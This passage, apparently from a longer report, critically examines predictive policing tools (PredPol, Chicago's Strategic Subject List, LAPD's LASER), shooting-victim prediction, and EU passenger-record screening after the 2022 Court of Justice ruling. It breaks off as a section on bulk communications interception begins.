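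Ensign and colleagues give an example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the second should get 52.4% of patrols. Under their formula, it gets 100% if only discoveries count, but 53.6% if reports and discoveries count equally. If discoveries make up only 6% of the weight, the error falls to about a tenth of a percentage point. The runaway loop is therefore a serious risk for drug offences but probably a small one for the burglaries and car thefts that PredPol forecast in Los Angeles. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that reports track true crime rates.

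The US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that victims reported less than half of violent and property crime to the police in 2022. It had earlier found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crime than white and higher-income ones, which would lead forecasts based on reports to send some extra patrols to their neighbourhoods even without a feedback loop. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate. Aggressive patrols could therefore reduce reporting and steer the forecasts away from a district that still has a lot of crime.

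Simulations often leave these effects out. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, treats police records as a complete list of crimes, assumes the same reporting rate everywhere and ignores any effect of patrols on crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's records with those of similar areas. The comparison can flag unusual reporting but cannot show how much crime goes unrecorded.

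### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

The best evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a study by Mohler and six colleagues. Five of the seven had a stake in the result, two as co-founders of PredPol and three as members of its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, which were both in the study.

The researchers first compared the algorithm's forecasts with those of police crime analysts, using only days when officers were not patrolling the boxes under test. The algorithm was clearly better at forecasting recorded crime. In Southwest Los Angeles, its boxes captured 4.7% of the targeted crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1%, while random boxes would have captured about 1%. In two divisions in Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes captured 9.8% and 6.8%, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

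The evidence that the algorithm reduced crime is much weaker. In three Los Angeles divisions, the researchers randomly chose each day whether officers would get the algorithm's map or the analyst's, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The paper reports a 7.4% fall in crime with the algorithm's maps, but this figure comes from a regression, not from comparing the randomised days. In the regression, days with more patrol time in the boxes had less crime. Officers patrolled the boxes when they were free, so low crime could have given them more time to patrol, rather than the patrols reducing crime.

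Comparing the randomised days directly shows almost no difference in crime. Foothill recorded 346 targeted crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. Southwest recorded 981 on 117 algorithm days and 986 on 117 analyst days. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later acknowledged in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the trial was too imprecise to show that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

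That paper used the same trial to look for racial bias. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes.

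These results are reassuring about the change from analysts to software, but they cannot show that either method was fair, because the analysts may also have sent officers to over-policed areas. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest. They also warned that the results might not hold for models that use data on arrests, or on offences that police pursue at their discretion.

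### What journalists found

The Markup and Gizmodo obtained PredPol's forecasts from an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them for 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of these, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four places and most Latino residents in seven. In most places, the software also targeted the areas where poorer households lived more heavily.

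Without an independent measure of crime, these figures cannot show how much of the difference came from biased records. PredPol argued that more patrols protected the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company declined for the same reason to use an adjusted algorithm its founders had studied, which would spread patrols more evenly between ethnic groups with some loss of accuracy.

The journalists also had arrest data from 11 departments. Arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Either officers ignored the daily forecasts or their patrols had little effect on arrests.

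A later check in Plainfield, New Jersey, excluded forecasts where a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime. The city had bought the software but hardly used it. Officers had visited only 129 of 23,760 forecast boxes, and officials said those visits were coincidental. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked whether each remaining forecast matched a crime of the predicted type, place and shift. The match rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

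Such low rates were partly unavoidable, because Plainfield received 80 boxes a day but recorded only about one crime a day of the types in the forecasts. Even in the more favourable Southwest trial, the algorithm captured only about one crime per 100 boxes. The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative, and in Plainfield it was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup called the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not calculate how many crimes randomly placed boxes would have captured.

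Wrong forecasts can still do harm. In The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the criminologist David Weisburd pointed out that sending police somewhere can have bad consequences. The article cites a study in which Black and Latino boys stopped by police suffered more emotional distress and later committed more offences.

### Bans and the tools in use in 2026

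Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020. The year before, the police department's inspector general could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime, MuckRock reported in *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing in June 2020, and Oakland followed in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Plainfield and Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using PredPol. Elgin's police chief wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

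PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own product, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but place-based forecasting continued. SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions* describes daily forecasts of patrol locations for all "Part 1" crimes, a standard American list of serious offences. The company says adoption has more than doubled and quotes a police commander in South Bend, Indiana, who credits the product with helping to reduce violent crime. Atlas of Surveillance's *Rocky Mount Police Department* lists the North Carolina force as another user.

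Cities can also respond to a forecast without sending more police. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis combining crime and land-use data showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Proactive Patrol* says the software will not model crimes that are highly susceptible to enforcement bias, which should limit the feedback loop. It also says ResourceRouter logs its forecasts and the time and place of patrols. If police forces released those logs, outsiders could repeat the Plainfield check in places where officers follow the forecasts. They would still have to work out whether a predicted crime didn't happen because the forecast was wrong or because a patrol prevented it.

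## Police lists of high-risk people in Chicago and Los Angeles

Police in Chicago and Los Angeles also tried to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in violence. Police used a PredPol forecast to patrol a block for a day or a shift, but they could keep visiting a person on a list for months, even if nobody suspected that person of a crime. Chicago's Strategic Subject List came from a statistical model, while analysts in Los Angeles compiled theirs by adding up points. Both cities had dropped their lists by the end of 2019.

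### Chicago's first list

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built Chicago's first model to estimate who was most likely to become a homicide victim. It drew on evidence that homicides cluster in social networks, and its only two inputs were first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims, both taken from arrest records. If police had arrested two people together and someone later killed one of them, the survivor had a first-degree link. Anyone arrested with the survivor on another occasion had a second-degree link.

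The model counted each person's links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the score faster as the number of links grew. It estimated the risk for some people with many links at thousands of times that of the general public. This was probably a quirk of the formula, so the researchers capped the scores at 500.

The police planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone whose score was at the cap. Headquarters staff then revised the selection using their own intelligence. The list sent to district commanders in March 2013 had 426 names and left out some people with higher scores than others who were included.

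### What happened to the 426 people

The police were unwilling to choose names at random, but the people they left off the list provided a comparison group. In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, followed both the people on the list and the comparison group for a year.

They began with 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim. These people were older on average than the 426 and had fewer arrests, so the researchers gave each of them a weight of

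p / (1 − p)

where p is the estimated probability that someone with that record would be on the list. A person with a probability of 50% counts as one person, and a person with a probability of 10% as a ninth of one. The weighted group closely matched the 426 in age, race and criminal history. Its average risk score was still lower (209 against 269), so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

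In the table, a ratio of 1 means that being on the list made no difference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.71 |
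| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.61 |
| Officer filled in a contact card | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

The list had no detectable effect on anyone's chance of being shot or killed. But the estimated ranges are wide because only three of the 426 listed people died by homicide. The program could have cut shooting injuries among listed people by half or increased them by half.

The city-level results are clearer. Homicides in Chicago had begun to fall before the list existed. After it came out, the city had about four fewer homicides a month than its earlier pattern predicted, but the researchers found declines of similar size or larger when they tested false start dates as early as October 2012. Three of the 405 people killed in the year after the list's release were on it, so saving all three would have reduced the total by less than 1%.

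The higher chance of arrest for a shooting is based on nine people arrested from the list, compared with five from the matched group. The difference could be due to chance, since the researchers tested five outcomes related to gun violence and found a significant difference in only one. If the effect is real, the list may have provoked violence or drawn police attention to people who would have fired a gun anyway. The researchers favour the second explanation because the police told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Such arrests may have solved real crimes, but they also make the model look more accurate if its developers count an arrest as a correct prediction.

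### Commanders with names but no plan

The researchers also interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts, 43 times in total, and observed 48 presentations at police performance meetings. Headquarters had given commanders almost no direction on what to do with the names. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list, and fewer than one in five included any guidance from senior officers. One suggestion was to look for ways to detain listed people for longer.

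Most commanders told officers to make contact with people on the list. Seven districts sent officers to listed people's homes or other known locations, ten told officers to approach listed people if they noticed them, and five did both. Only one district had a formal program, in which the commander and a non-profit worker visited listed people to warn them that they were in danger. Saunders and colleagues could not tell whether the list failed because this kind of prediction cannot work or because nobody had worked out how to use it.

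The police replied in 2016 that the study was out of date. They told Chicago magazine that they were now using Version 5 of the list, that it was more than three times as accurate, and that every district used the interventions that went with it. Saunders answered that a better list would probably not change the findings, because the police had not known what to do with the list.

### Scores for everyone with a recent arrest

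The later versions covered far more people. They scored everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, about 400,000 people by Version 5. The model no longer used co-arrest links. Its inputs were the person's age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, injuries in shootings or serious assaults, gang affiliation, and a measure of whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. It now predicted whether someone would be involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender, without distinguishing between the two.

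The Chicago Sun-Times obtained the data, without names, after a legal dispute. Posadas (2017), *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the research group Upturn, found that age alone explained about 89% of the variation in scores. The police said they paid attention to scores of 250 and above, but 72% of the people in the data had reached that level, so the threshold did little to help officers choose among them.

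The list's wide coverage also makes some of the department's accuracy claims less impressive. In May 2016 the department reported that three-quarters of the year's shooting victims were on the list. In the RAND study, 79% of homicide victims had a criminal history, so a list of everyone with an arrest record would do about as well without a model. By contrast, a New York Times analysis that Posadas cites found that the 1,400 highest-scoring people were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016.

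### Why Chicago stopped

The Chicago police ended the program on 1 November 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) described six areas of concern, including unreliable scores, poor training and weak access controls. The federal government had spent $3.8 million on the models, but nobody had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. The department's claim that Version 5 was three times as accurate therefore had no independent support.

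The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, when they launched a sixth version that no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation. During that time, staying out of trouble did not lower a person's score, and newly arrested people had no score. Shooting victims who had never been arrested had no score either, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they had arrested, including those arrested for a driving offence.

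Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer believed that all of them were. In fact, 16% were confirmed members. Every sworn officer could see the scores, and from March 2015 arrest reports mentioned them. Senior staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office had all received some scores or information about them.

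The models also counted an arrest as evidence of an offence even if prosecutors had dropped the case or a court had acquitted the person. A high score could lead to a "custom notification", a visit to warn someone about the risk and offer social services. A person who had received one could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if the arrests that raised their score had never led to a conviction.

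### Points and bulletins in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police started Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in 2011 in Newton, one of the city's 21 police areas. Official material compared removing offenders to surgically removing tumours. One part of the operation sent patrols to crime hotspots. The other was the Chronic Offender Program, which the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined in detail.

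Analysts read arrest reports, crime reports and the cards that officers filled in after interviewing people in the street. They looked for people connected with violence or guns and then scored them:

| Item | Original points | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior handgun arrest | 5 for each gun incident in two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in two years |
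| "Quality police contacts" in two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 people with the most points in each area became its Chronic Offenders. An analyst produced a bulletin on each, with a photograph, home address, vehicles, criminal history and recent police contacts, for officers to see at roll call or on their car computers. The bulletin included an approved statement that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop or an arrest.

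Many of the people listed did not fit the program's focus on violent offenders. Of the 637 people in the database, 255 had points broken down by category. Of those 255, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Another 112 people had no points at all, apparently because some areas had selected people on the recommendation of detectives or patrol officers.

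The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General visited eight areas and found different practices in each. Five accepted informal referrals, and two did not use the points system. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. One area told officers to try to contact its Chronic Offenders every day, and two did nothing further after making their lists. Staff often had sensible local reasons for these differences, but a person's chance of getting on a list depended partly on where they lived.

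### How police contact could add points

Because each police contact added a point, officers' attention could raise a person's rank. Suppose a man is on probation, has a past arrest for carrying a handgun, and appears in police records as a gang member. Under the original rules he has 15 points, and the person in twelfth place in his area has 16. Officers stop and interview him twice, and an analyst counts both contacts, so he rises to 17 points and joins the list. His bulletin then encourages officers to look for him, and each new interview can add another point.

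The department had no written definition of a "quality" contact. Staff said it meant an interview connected to a gun incident. That definition would have limited the feedback loop if analysts had applied it consistently. A guidance document said that officers who saw Chronic Offenders "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go". It added that stops should be legal "in many situations", and the inspector general wanted that changed to all situations.

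The records suggest that most people did not go through this loop many times. More than half of the 255 people had fewer than five contact points, although several had between 20 and 45. Nearly half of the people in the database had at most one follow-up entry. When officers tried to check on someone, they usually could not find the person. These figures are incomplete, because for about half the entries nobody could tell whether the program had prompted the activity.

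The best evidence in the program's favour comes from Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The research firm that helped design LASER reported that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other areas. However, Newton was also using the hotspot patrols, so the fall cannot show that the offender list worked.

The police suspended the list in August 2018, but the public did not find out until March 2019, according to Government Technology's *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program*. The rest of LASER ended in April 2019. The department had planned a revised offender program that would drop gang membership and police contacts as criteria, consider only people with a history of serious violent crime, and allow appeals.

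### Predicting who will be shot

A model can find people in serious danger even if police use the information badly. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot, compared with 0.2% of Chicagoans overall.

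The researchers chose to predict who would be shot rather than who would be arrested for a shooting. Many shootings never lead to an arrest, and police decisions affect who gets arrested. Victims are easier to count because the police usually learn about a gunshot injury whether or not anyone predicted it. Predicting victims therefore largely avoids the problem of selective labels. It also let the researchers check whether the model exaggerated the danger to groups with more police contact. On average it did not, and its predicted victims had almost the same mix of race, age and sex as the actual victims.

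The model still missed most victims. During the test period, 4,244 people were shot, but only 486 of them were among the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk. People with little or no police record got no prediction. The model could make predictions for 78% of the Black men who were shot, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups. The people with the highest predicted risk were overwhelmingly Black men, and almost none were women, so services offered only to them could miss many victims of domestic violence.

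Predicting who is at high risk is useful only if there is an effective service to offer them. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) tested a program called READI in a randomised trial of 2,456 men in Chicago. READI offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change thoughts that can lead to violence. A closely related model chose some of the men, outreach workers recommended others, and a smaller group came from jail, prison or parole. Taking part was voluntary, and the program did not give law enforcement information about the men the model chose.

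After 20 months, the program had made no significant difference to its main outcome, a combined measure of serious violence. Among the men whom outreach workers had recommended, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimization in such crimes fell by 43%. Those improvements were concentrated among men who also had high predicted risk. The results make a better case for using a model alongside people who know the community than for relying on the model alone.

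### Offering help or looking for suspects

A wrong prediction does much less harm when the list is used to offer help. Of the 500 people at highest predicted risk, more than 400 were not shot within 18 months. If a charity offers all 500 a job, those who were never in danger can refuse it or benefit from it. The main harm is that someone in greater need may miss out. If detectives use the same list to look for suspects, hundreds of people come under suspicion because they were predicted to be at high risk of being shot.

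Heller and colleagues oppose using their predictions to direct policing. They had no measure of who commits shootings, so they could not say whether likely victims are also likely offenders. Chicago's official list combined the two. Being shot was one input to its score, and commanders could use that score as one of ten criteria for a program of tougher prosecution. The sheriff's office also used the scores for a voluntary anti-violence program for people in custody, so the same score could lead to anger-management classes or a longer sentence.

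A list may also make the people on it wary of the help they are offered. *'Handled with care'*, a 2017 study of policing in Amsterdam, describes the city's Top600, a list of people the authorities considered persistent offenders. A young man on the list said that officers called out to him by name in the street. An officer told the researcher that this could be a deliberate way of dealing with someone who would not cooperate.

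### The EU ban and its limits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Under the Act's preamble, characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car should not be enough by themselves.

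The word "solely" leaves authorities considerable room to argue that a system falls outside the ban, either because it also relies on facts about a person's conduct or because an official weighs the score along with other evidence. The Act provides for such systems by classing police tools that predict offending on a broader basis as high-risk, which makes them subject to extra requirements instead of a ban. It also allows AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

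The ban would probably have covered using Chicago's Version 5 score alone to predict who would shoot someone. It is less clear whether it would have covered a commander's use of the score along with nine other criteria. The Los Angeles points system might have fallen outside the Act altogether, because people wrote the rules and analysts added up the points, and the Act does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people. The ban does not apply to forecasts about places, like PredPol's, or to predictions of who will become a victim, although police systems for predicting victims are also high-risk.

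Britain is outside the EU, and its government has explored individual prediction more recently. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice project to predict who would commit homicide. The ministry said the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction, but Statewatch said the data would include people who had never been convicted of anything.

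## Screening air passengers and the 2022 EU court ruling

Unlike Chicago's police, who scored people they had already arrested, European Union countries screen almost everyone who flies into or out of the EU, whether or not anyone suspects them of a crime. They do so under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, a 2016 law that applies in every member state except Denmark. Software compares airline bookings with police databases and lists of suspicious travel patterns, and officials look only at the passengers it picks out. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it so narrowly that many national laws needed to change. The court also restricted the use of machine learning.

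### From booking to border check

A passenger name record is the file an airline keeps on a booking. It may include the route, contact details, travel agent, method of payment, seat and baggage, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years. Much of this information comes from passengers and is unverified.

Airlines send the records to a national Passenger Information Unit one or two days before departure. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, and with "pre-determined criteria", rules that describe suspicious travel. The Commission gives the example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route who bought a ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Other criteria cover luggage that does not fit the length of the stay, or a route longer and more expensive than a tourist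 would choose.

If the software finds a match, someone in the unit must review it. The reviewer either discards it or passes it to the police, customs or another authority, which may then check the passenger at the airport. If there is no match, nobody looks at the record at this stage.

A false database match often involves two people with the same name, and a reviewer can usually settle it by comparing other details. Matches with the screening criteria are harder to check because the recorded facts can be accurate. If a passenger did pay cash for a late ticket, the reviewer has to judge why.

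The criteria have led authorities to some real suspects. In one case, they suggested that a passenger might be going to a terrorist training camp. The person's travel history showed repeated trips to the same place and attempts to hide the destination, and the authorities later confirmed a link to a violent extremist organisation. National authorities supplied such examples to the Commission, so the examples show that screening can work but not how often it does.

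### How many matches survive review

The Commission's figures cover all passengers whose data the units collected:

| Year | Matched by software | Passed on after review | Share of matches discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) states, citing the same review, that at least five out of six matches in these two years proved incorrect. The published percentages give a slightly lower share for 2019. At the 2019 rates, screening 100 million passengers would produce 590,000 matches, of which reviewers would discard 480,000.

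The Commission took the low percentages as evidence that screening was well targeted. But a match kept after review is only a reason for further checks, and the figures do not show how many of those passengers had done anything wrong. The units often did not know, because police and other authorities gave them little feedback. Discarded matches are not all cases of mistaken identity, since some units also drop matches for offences that the directive does not cover. The figures also combine database matches with criteria matches, so they cannot show how well the criteria work.

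### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a very accurate test will flag mostly innocent people if its targets are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000,000 passengers are targets. If the test catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other passengers | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
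| All | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The hit rate is 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%. Judging the test by its 0.1% error rate while ignoring how rare targets are is the base-rate fallacy. The test is still informative, because a flagged passenger is almost 900 times as likely to be a target as a passenger chosen at random. But for half of the flagged passengers to be targets, the test could flag only about one innocent passenger in 111,000.

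Human review reduces the problem without removing it. If reviewers cleared five out of every six flagged passengers and kept all nine targets, they would still pass on about 168 people, 159 of them innocent. In practice they might also clear some of the targets.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on how common the target is. If 1,000 of the million passengers were targets, the same test would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other people, so about 47% of those flagged would be real targets. Screening could therefore be reasonably accurate for a fairly common kind of smuggling, but it would work badly for terrorism, the directive's best-known purpose.

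### The narrow reading that saved the directive

In July 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that implemented the directive. The Belgian judges referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, which answered them on 21 June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19).

The Court found that the directive created "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance and seriously interfered with privacy and data protection. But EU judges must, where possible, interpret a law so that it remains valid. The Court therefore upheld the directive by reading strict limits into it.

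Units may screen only for terrorism and for serious crime with an objective link, direct or indirect, to air travel. The directive allows comparison with "relevant databases", a term that could have included almost anything, but the Court confined it to databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. A government may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and be able to justify the choice.

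The directive also requires units to keep everyone's data for five years. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), after the first six months they may keep data only on passengers about whom there is objective evidence of a risk. A match upheld on review can count as such evidence, so selection can also affect how long the authorities keep a person's travel history.

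This limit protects the passengers who were not selected, but it makes the criteria harder to test. The Commission had argued that units needed several years of data on all passengers to learn what normal travel looks like and test new criteria. The Dutch SyRI law created a similar difficulty by requiring officials to destroy the data of people they had ruled out.

The Court accepted that the system produced many false positives. It held that these did not make the system unsuitable, because screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk, but that its suitability depended essentially on human review. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the Court did not say how many false positives would be too many. The Court also did not address the base-rate problem, which came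 up at the hearing. This is a serious gap, because better review procedures would not change how rare the targets are.

### What the Court required of criteria and reviewers

The directive forbids criteria based on sensitive characteristics, such as a passenger's ethnicity, religion, politics, union membership, health or sexuality. The Court held that this ban also covers neutral criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A passenger's address, for example, may indicate ethnic origin or religion.

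The criteria must target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect, and must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. Units must also review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false positives.

Reviewers need objective rules for judging a match, and the unit must document its work. Reviewers may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion, or one they have reason to believe is discriminatory. The police must give the reviewer's conclusion priority over the software's output. The police also may not take a decision that significantly affects someone solely because of automated processing, a rule that resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and its law-enforcement counterpart.

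A passenger has no automatic right to see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria, the software's operation and all the evidence, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. The Hague court had been less demanding in the SyRI case, where it left open whether other safeguards could make up for a secret model.

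These rights are of little use to passengers who do not know that the software flagged them. Thönnes and Vavoula think the ruling implies a duty to notify people after a verified match. Neither the directive nor most national laws expressly contain such a duty.

They also doubt that officials can properly assess thousands of false matches, and warn that reviewers may be more willing to accept those that fit their own prejudices. Janneke Gerards similarly argues in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that relying on officials' experience may simply replace one risk of discrimination with another. According to the official figures, reviewers discarded more than four in five matches, which suggests that they do not simply approve whatever the software finds. The figures cannot show whether reviewers discarded the right matches.

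### Whether the ruling bans machine learning

Before the ruling, Thönnes (2021) noted that researchers and policy papers generally expected the criteria to come from self-learning algorithms. The Court held that the word "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, "without human intervention or review".

The Court also objected to the opacity of artificial intelligence. If nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer cannot properly check it. The passenger may also be unable to show that the result was discriminatory, and so lose the right to an effective remedy.

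Suppose a unit wants to use records of past drug cases. Its analysts could study the cases and write rules by hand. They could instead train a model on the cases, test and approve it, and leave its weights fixed until they approve a new version. Or they could let the model adjust its own weights every night as new results come in. The ruling allows handwritten rules if they meet its other requirements and forbids the self-adjusting model. It is less clear whether the ruling allows the fixed model.

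*A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria, which could also rule out a fixed model. Gerards finds the passage "rather ambiguous" and concludes that machine learning may help set criteria only under very strict conditions. Another post, on Verfassungsblog (2023), interprets the ruling as excluding self-learning algorithms as long as humans cannot understand their output.

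The Court's wording favours allowing the fixed model, because people approve every change to it. But the Court's objection to opacity applies to any model that people cannot follow, even one that does not change itself. The ruling is therefore best read as allowing a fixed model only if staff can explain each match. Amsterdam's explainable welfare model would have been more likely to meet that test than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. The directive also lets units analyse past passenger data to create or update criteria, so software could probably suggest a pattern for an analyst to check and turn into a rule.

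The ban on self-adjusting models makes it harder to keep up when smugglers change their routes. Gerards points out that an algorithm that cannot adapt soon loses its relevance. She also warns that a model that keeps learning from biased data can reinforce discrimination. Requiring people to approve each update is slower, but it gives them a chance to notice if this is happening.

### What has changed since 2022

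The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the original dispute, so the case went back to the Belgian Constitutional Court. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

Governments were reluctant to give up screening flights within the EU. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* quotes a note in which the Czech presidency of the EU Council said there were "strong operational reasons" to continue. Several delegations said that screening only some flights had significant disadvantages, and the presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the ruling. That November, members of the European Parliament were concerned that governments were trying to get around the ruling, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

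Countries were still slow to change their laws almost three years after the ruling. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) said in March that some had begun to adapt, but that there was a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the EU. The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, urged legislatures to amend their laws as soon as possible. It reissued the statement in July 2026 with only an editorial change to a footnote, so the assessment still describes the position in early 2025.

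The Commission's 2020 review had already shown some of the necessary changes. Four countries' laws specifically allowed passenger data to be used for national security, and the Court later held that the directive's list of purposes was exhaustive. Four countries had not correctly adopted the ban on discriminatory criteria.

The European Data Protection Board interprets the ruling strictly, saying that the facts used to target travellers must be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion even before the automated assessment begins. That is hard to reconcile with screening everyone, because a late cash booking may justify a closer look but is weak evidence of a serious crime. The board is more flexible about flights within the EU. It accepts that a small country with few airports may end up screening practically all such flights, provided it has assessed each flight's inclusion and limited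 the period and scope of screening. It recommends repeating the assessment at least every six months.

EU legislators have put part of the ruling into Regulation 2025/13, which sets criteria for choosing which flights within the EU to screen. The board considers these criteria consistent with the ruling. The regulation also covers advance passenger information, the identity details that airlines collect at check-in. According to the European Commission's overview page, *Passenger name record (PNR)*, airlines will send both this information and passenger name records through a central EU router, which the authorities and the industry will introduce over several years. Better identity data should help reviewers rule out people who share a name with a suspect, but it will not explain booking details such as a late ticket bought with cash.

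The Commission is also evaluating the directive. It was preparing a public consultation in November 2024, according to ERA's *EC consults on Passenger Name Records Directive* (2024). Separate results for databases and criteria would help show whether the criteria are worth their false positives, as would information on what happened after units passed matches on.

New agreements with neighbouring countries took effect while that work continued. Nandkeolyar (2026), in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*, gives 1 December 2026 as the starting date for both countries. Teige (2026), in *Iceland Extends Airport Booking Data Collection*, reports that Iceland may keep every passenger's record for an initial period set by its own law. After that, it may keep only the records of passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk, normally for no more than five years. Iceland's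 agreement thus includes the Court's distinction, while the directive still provides for keeping everyone's data for five years.

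## Search terms in bulk interception of communications

Bulk interception filters private messages much as passenger screening filters airline bookings. An intelligence agency taps the links that carry international communications, and software uses search terms called selectors, such as email addresses or phone numbers, to find the small share of messages that an analyst may read.

Much of what is publicly known about this filtering in Britain emerged after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the country's signals intelligence agency. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described GCHQ's systems in March 2015, and the European Court of Human Rights summarised that account in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021).

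### From the cable to the analyst

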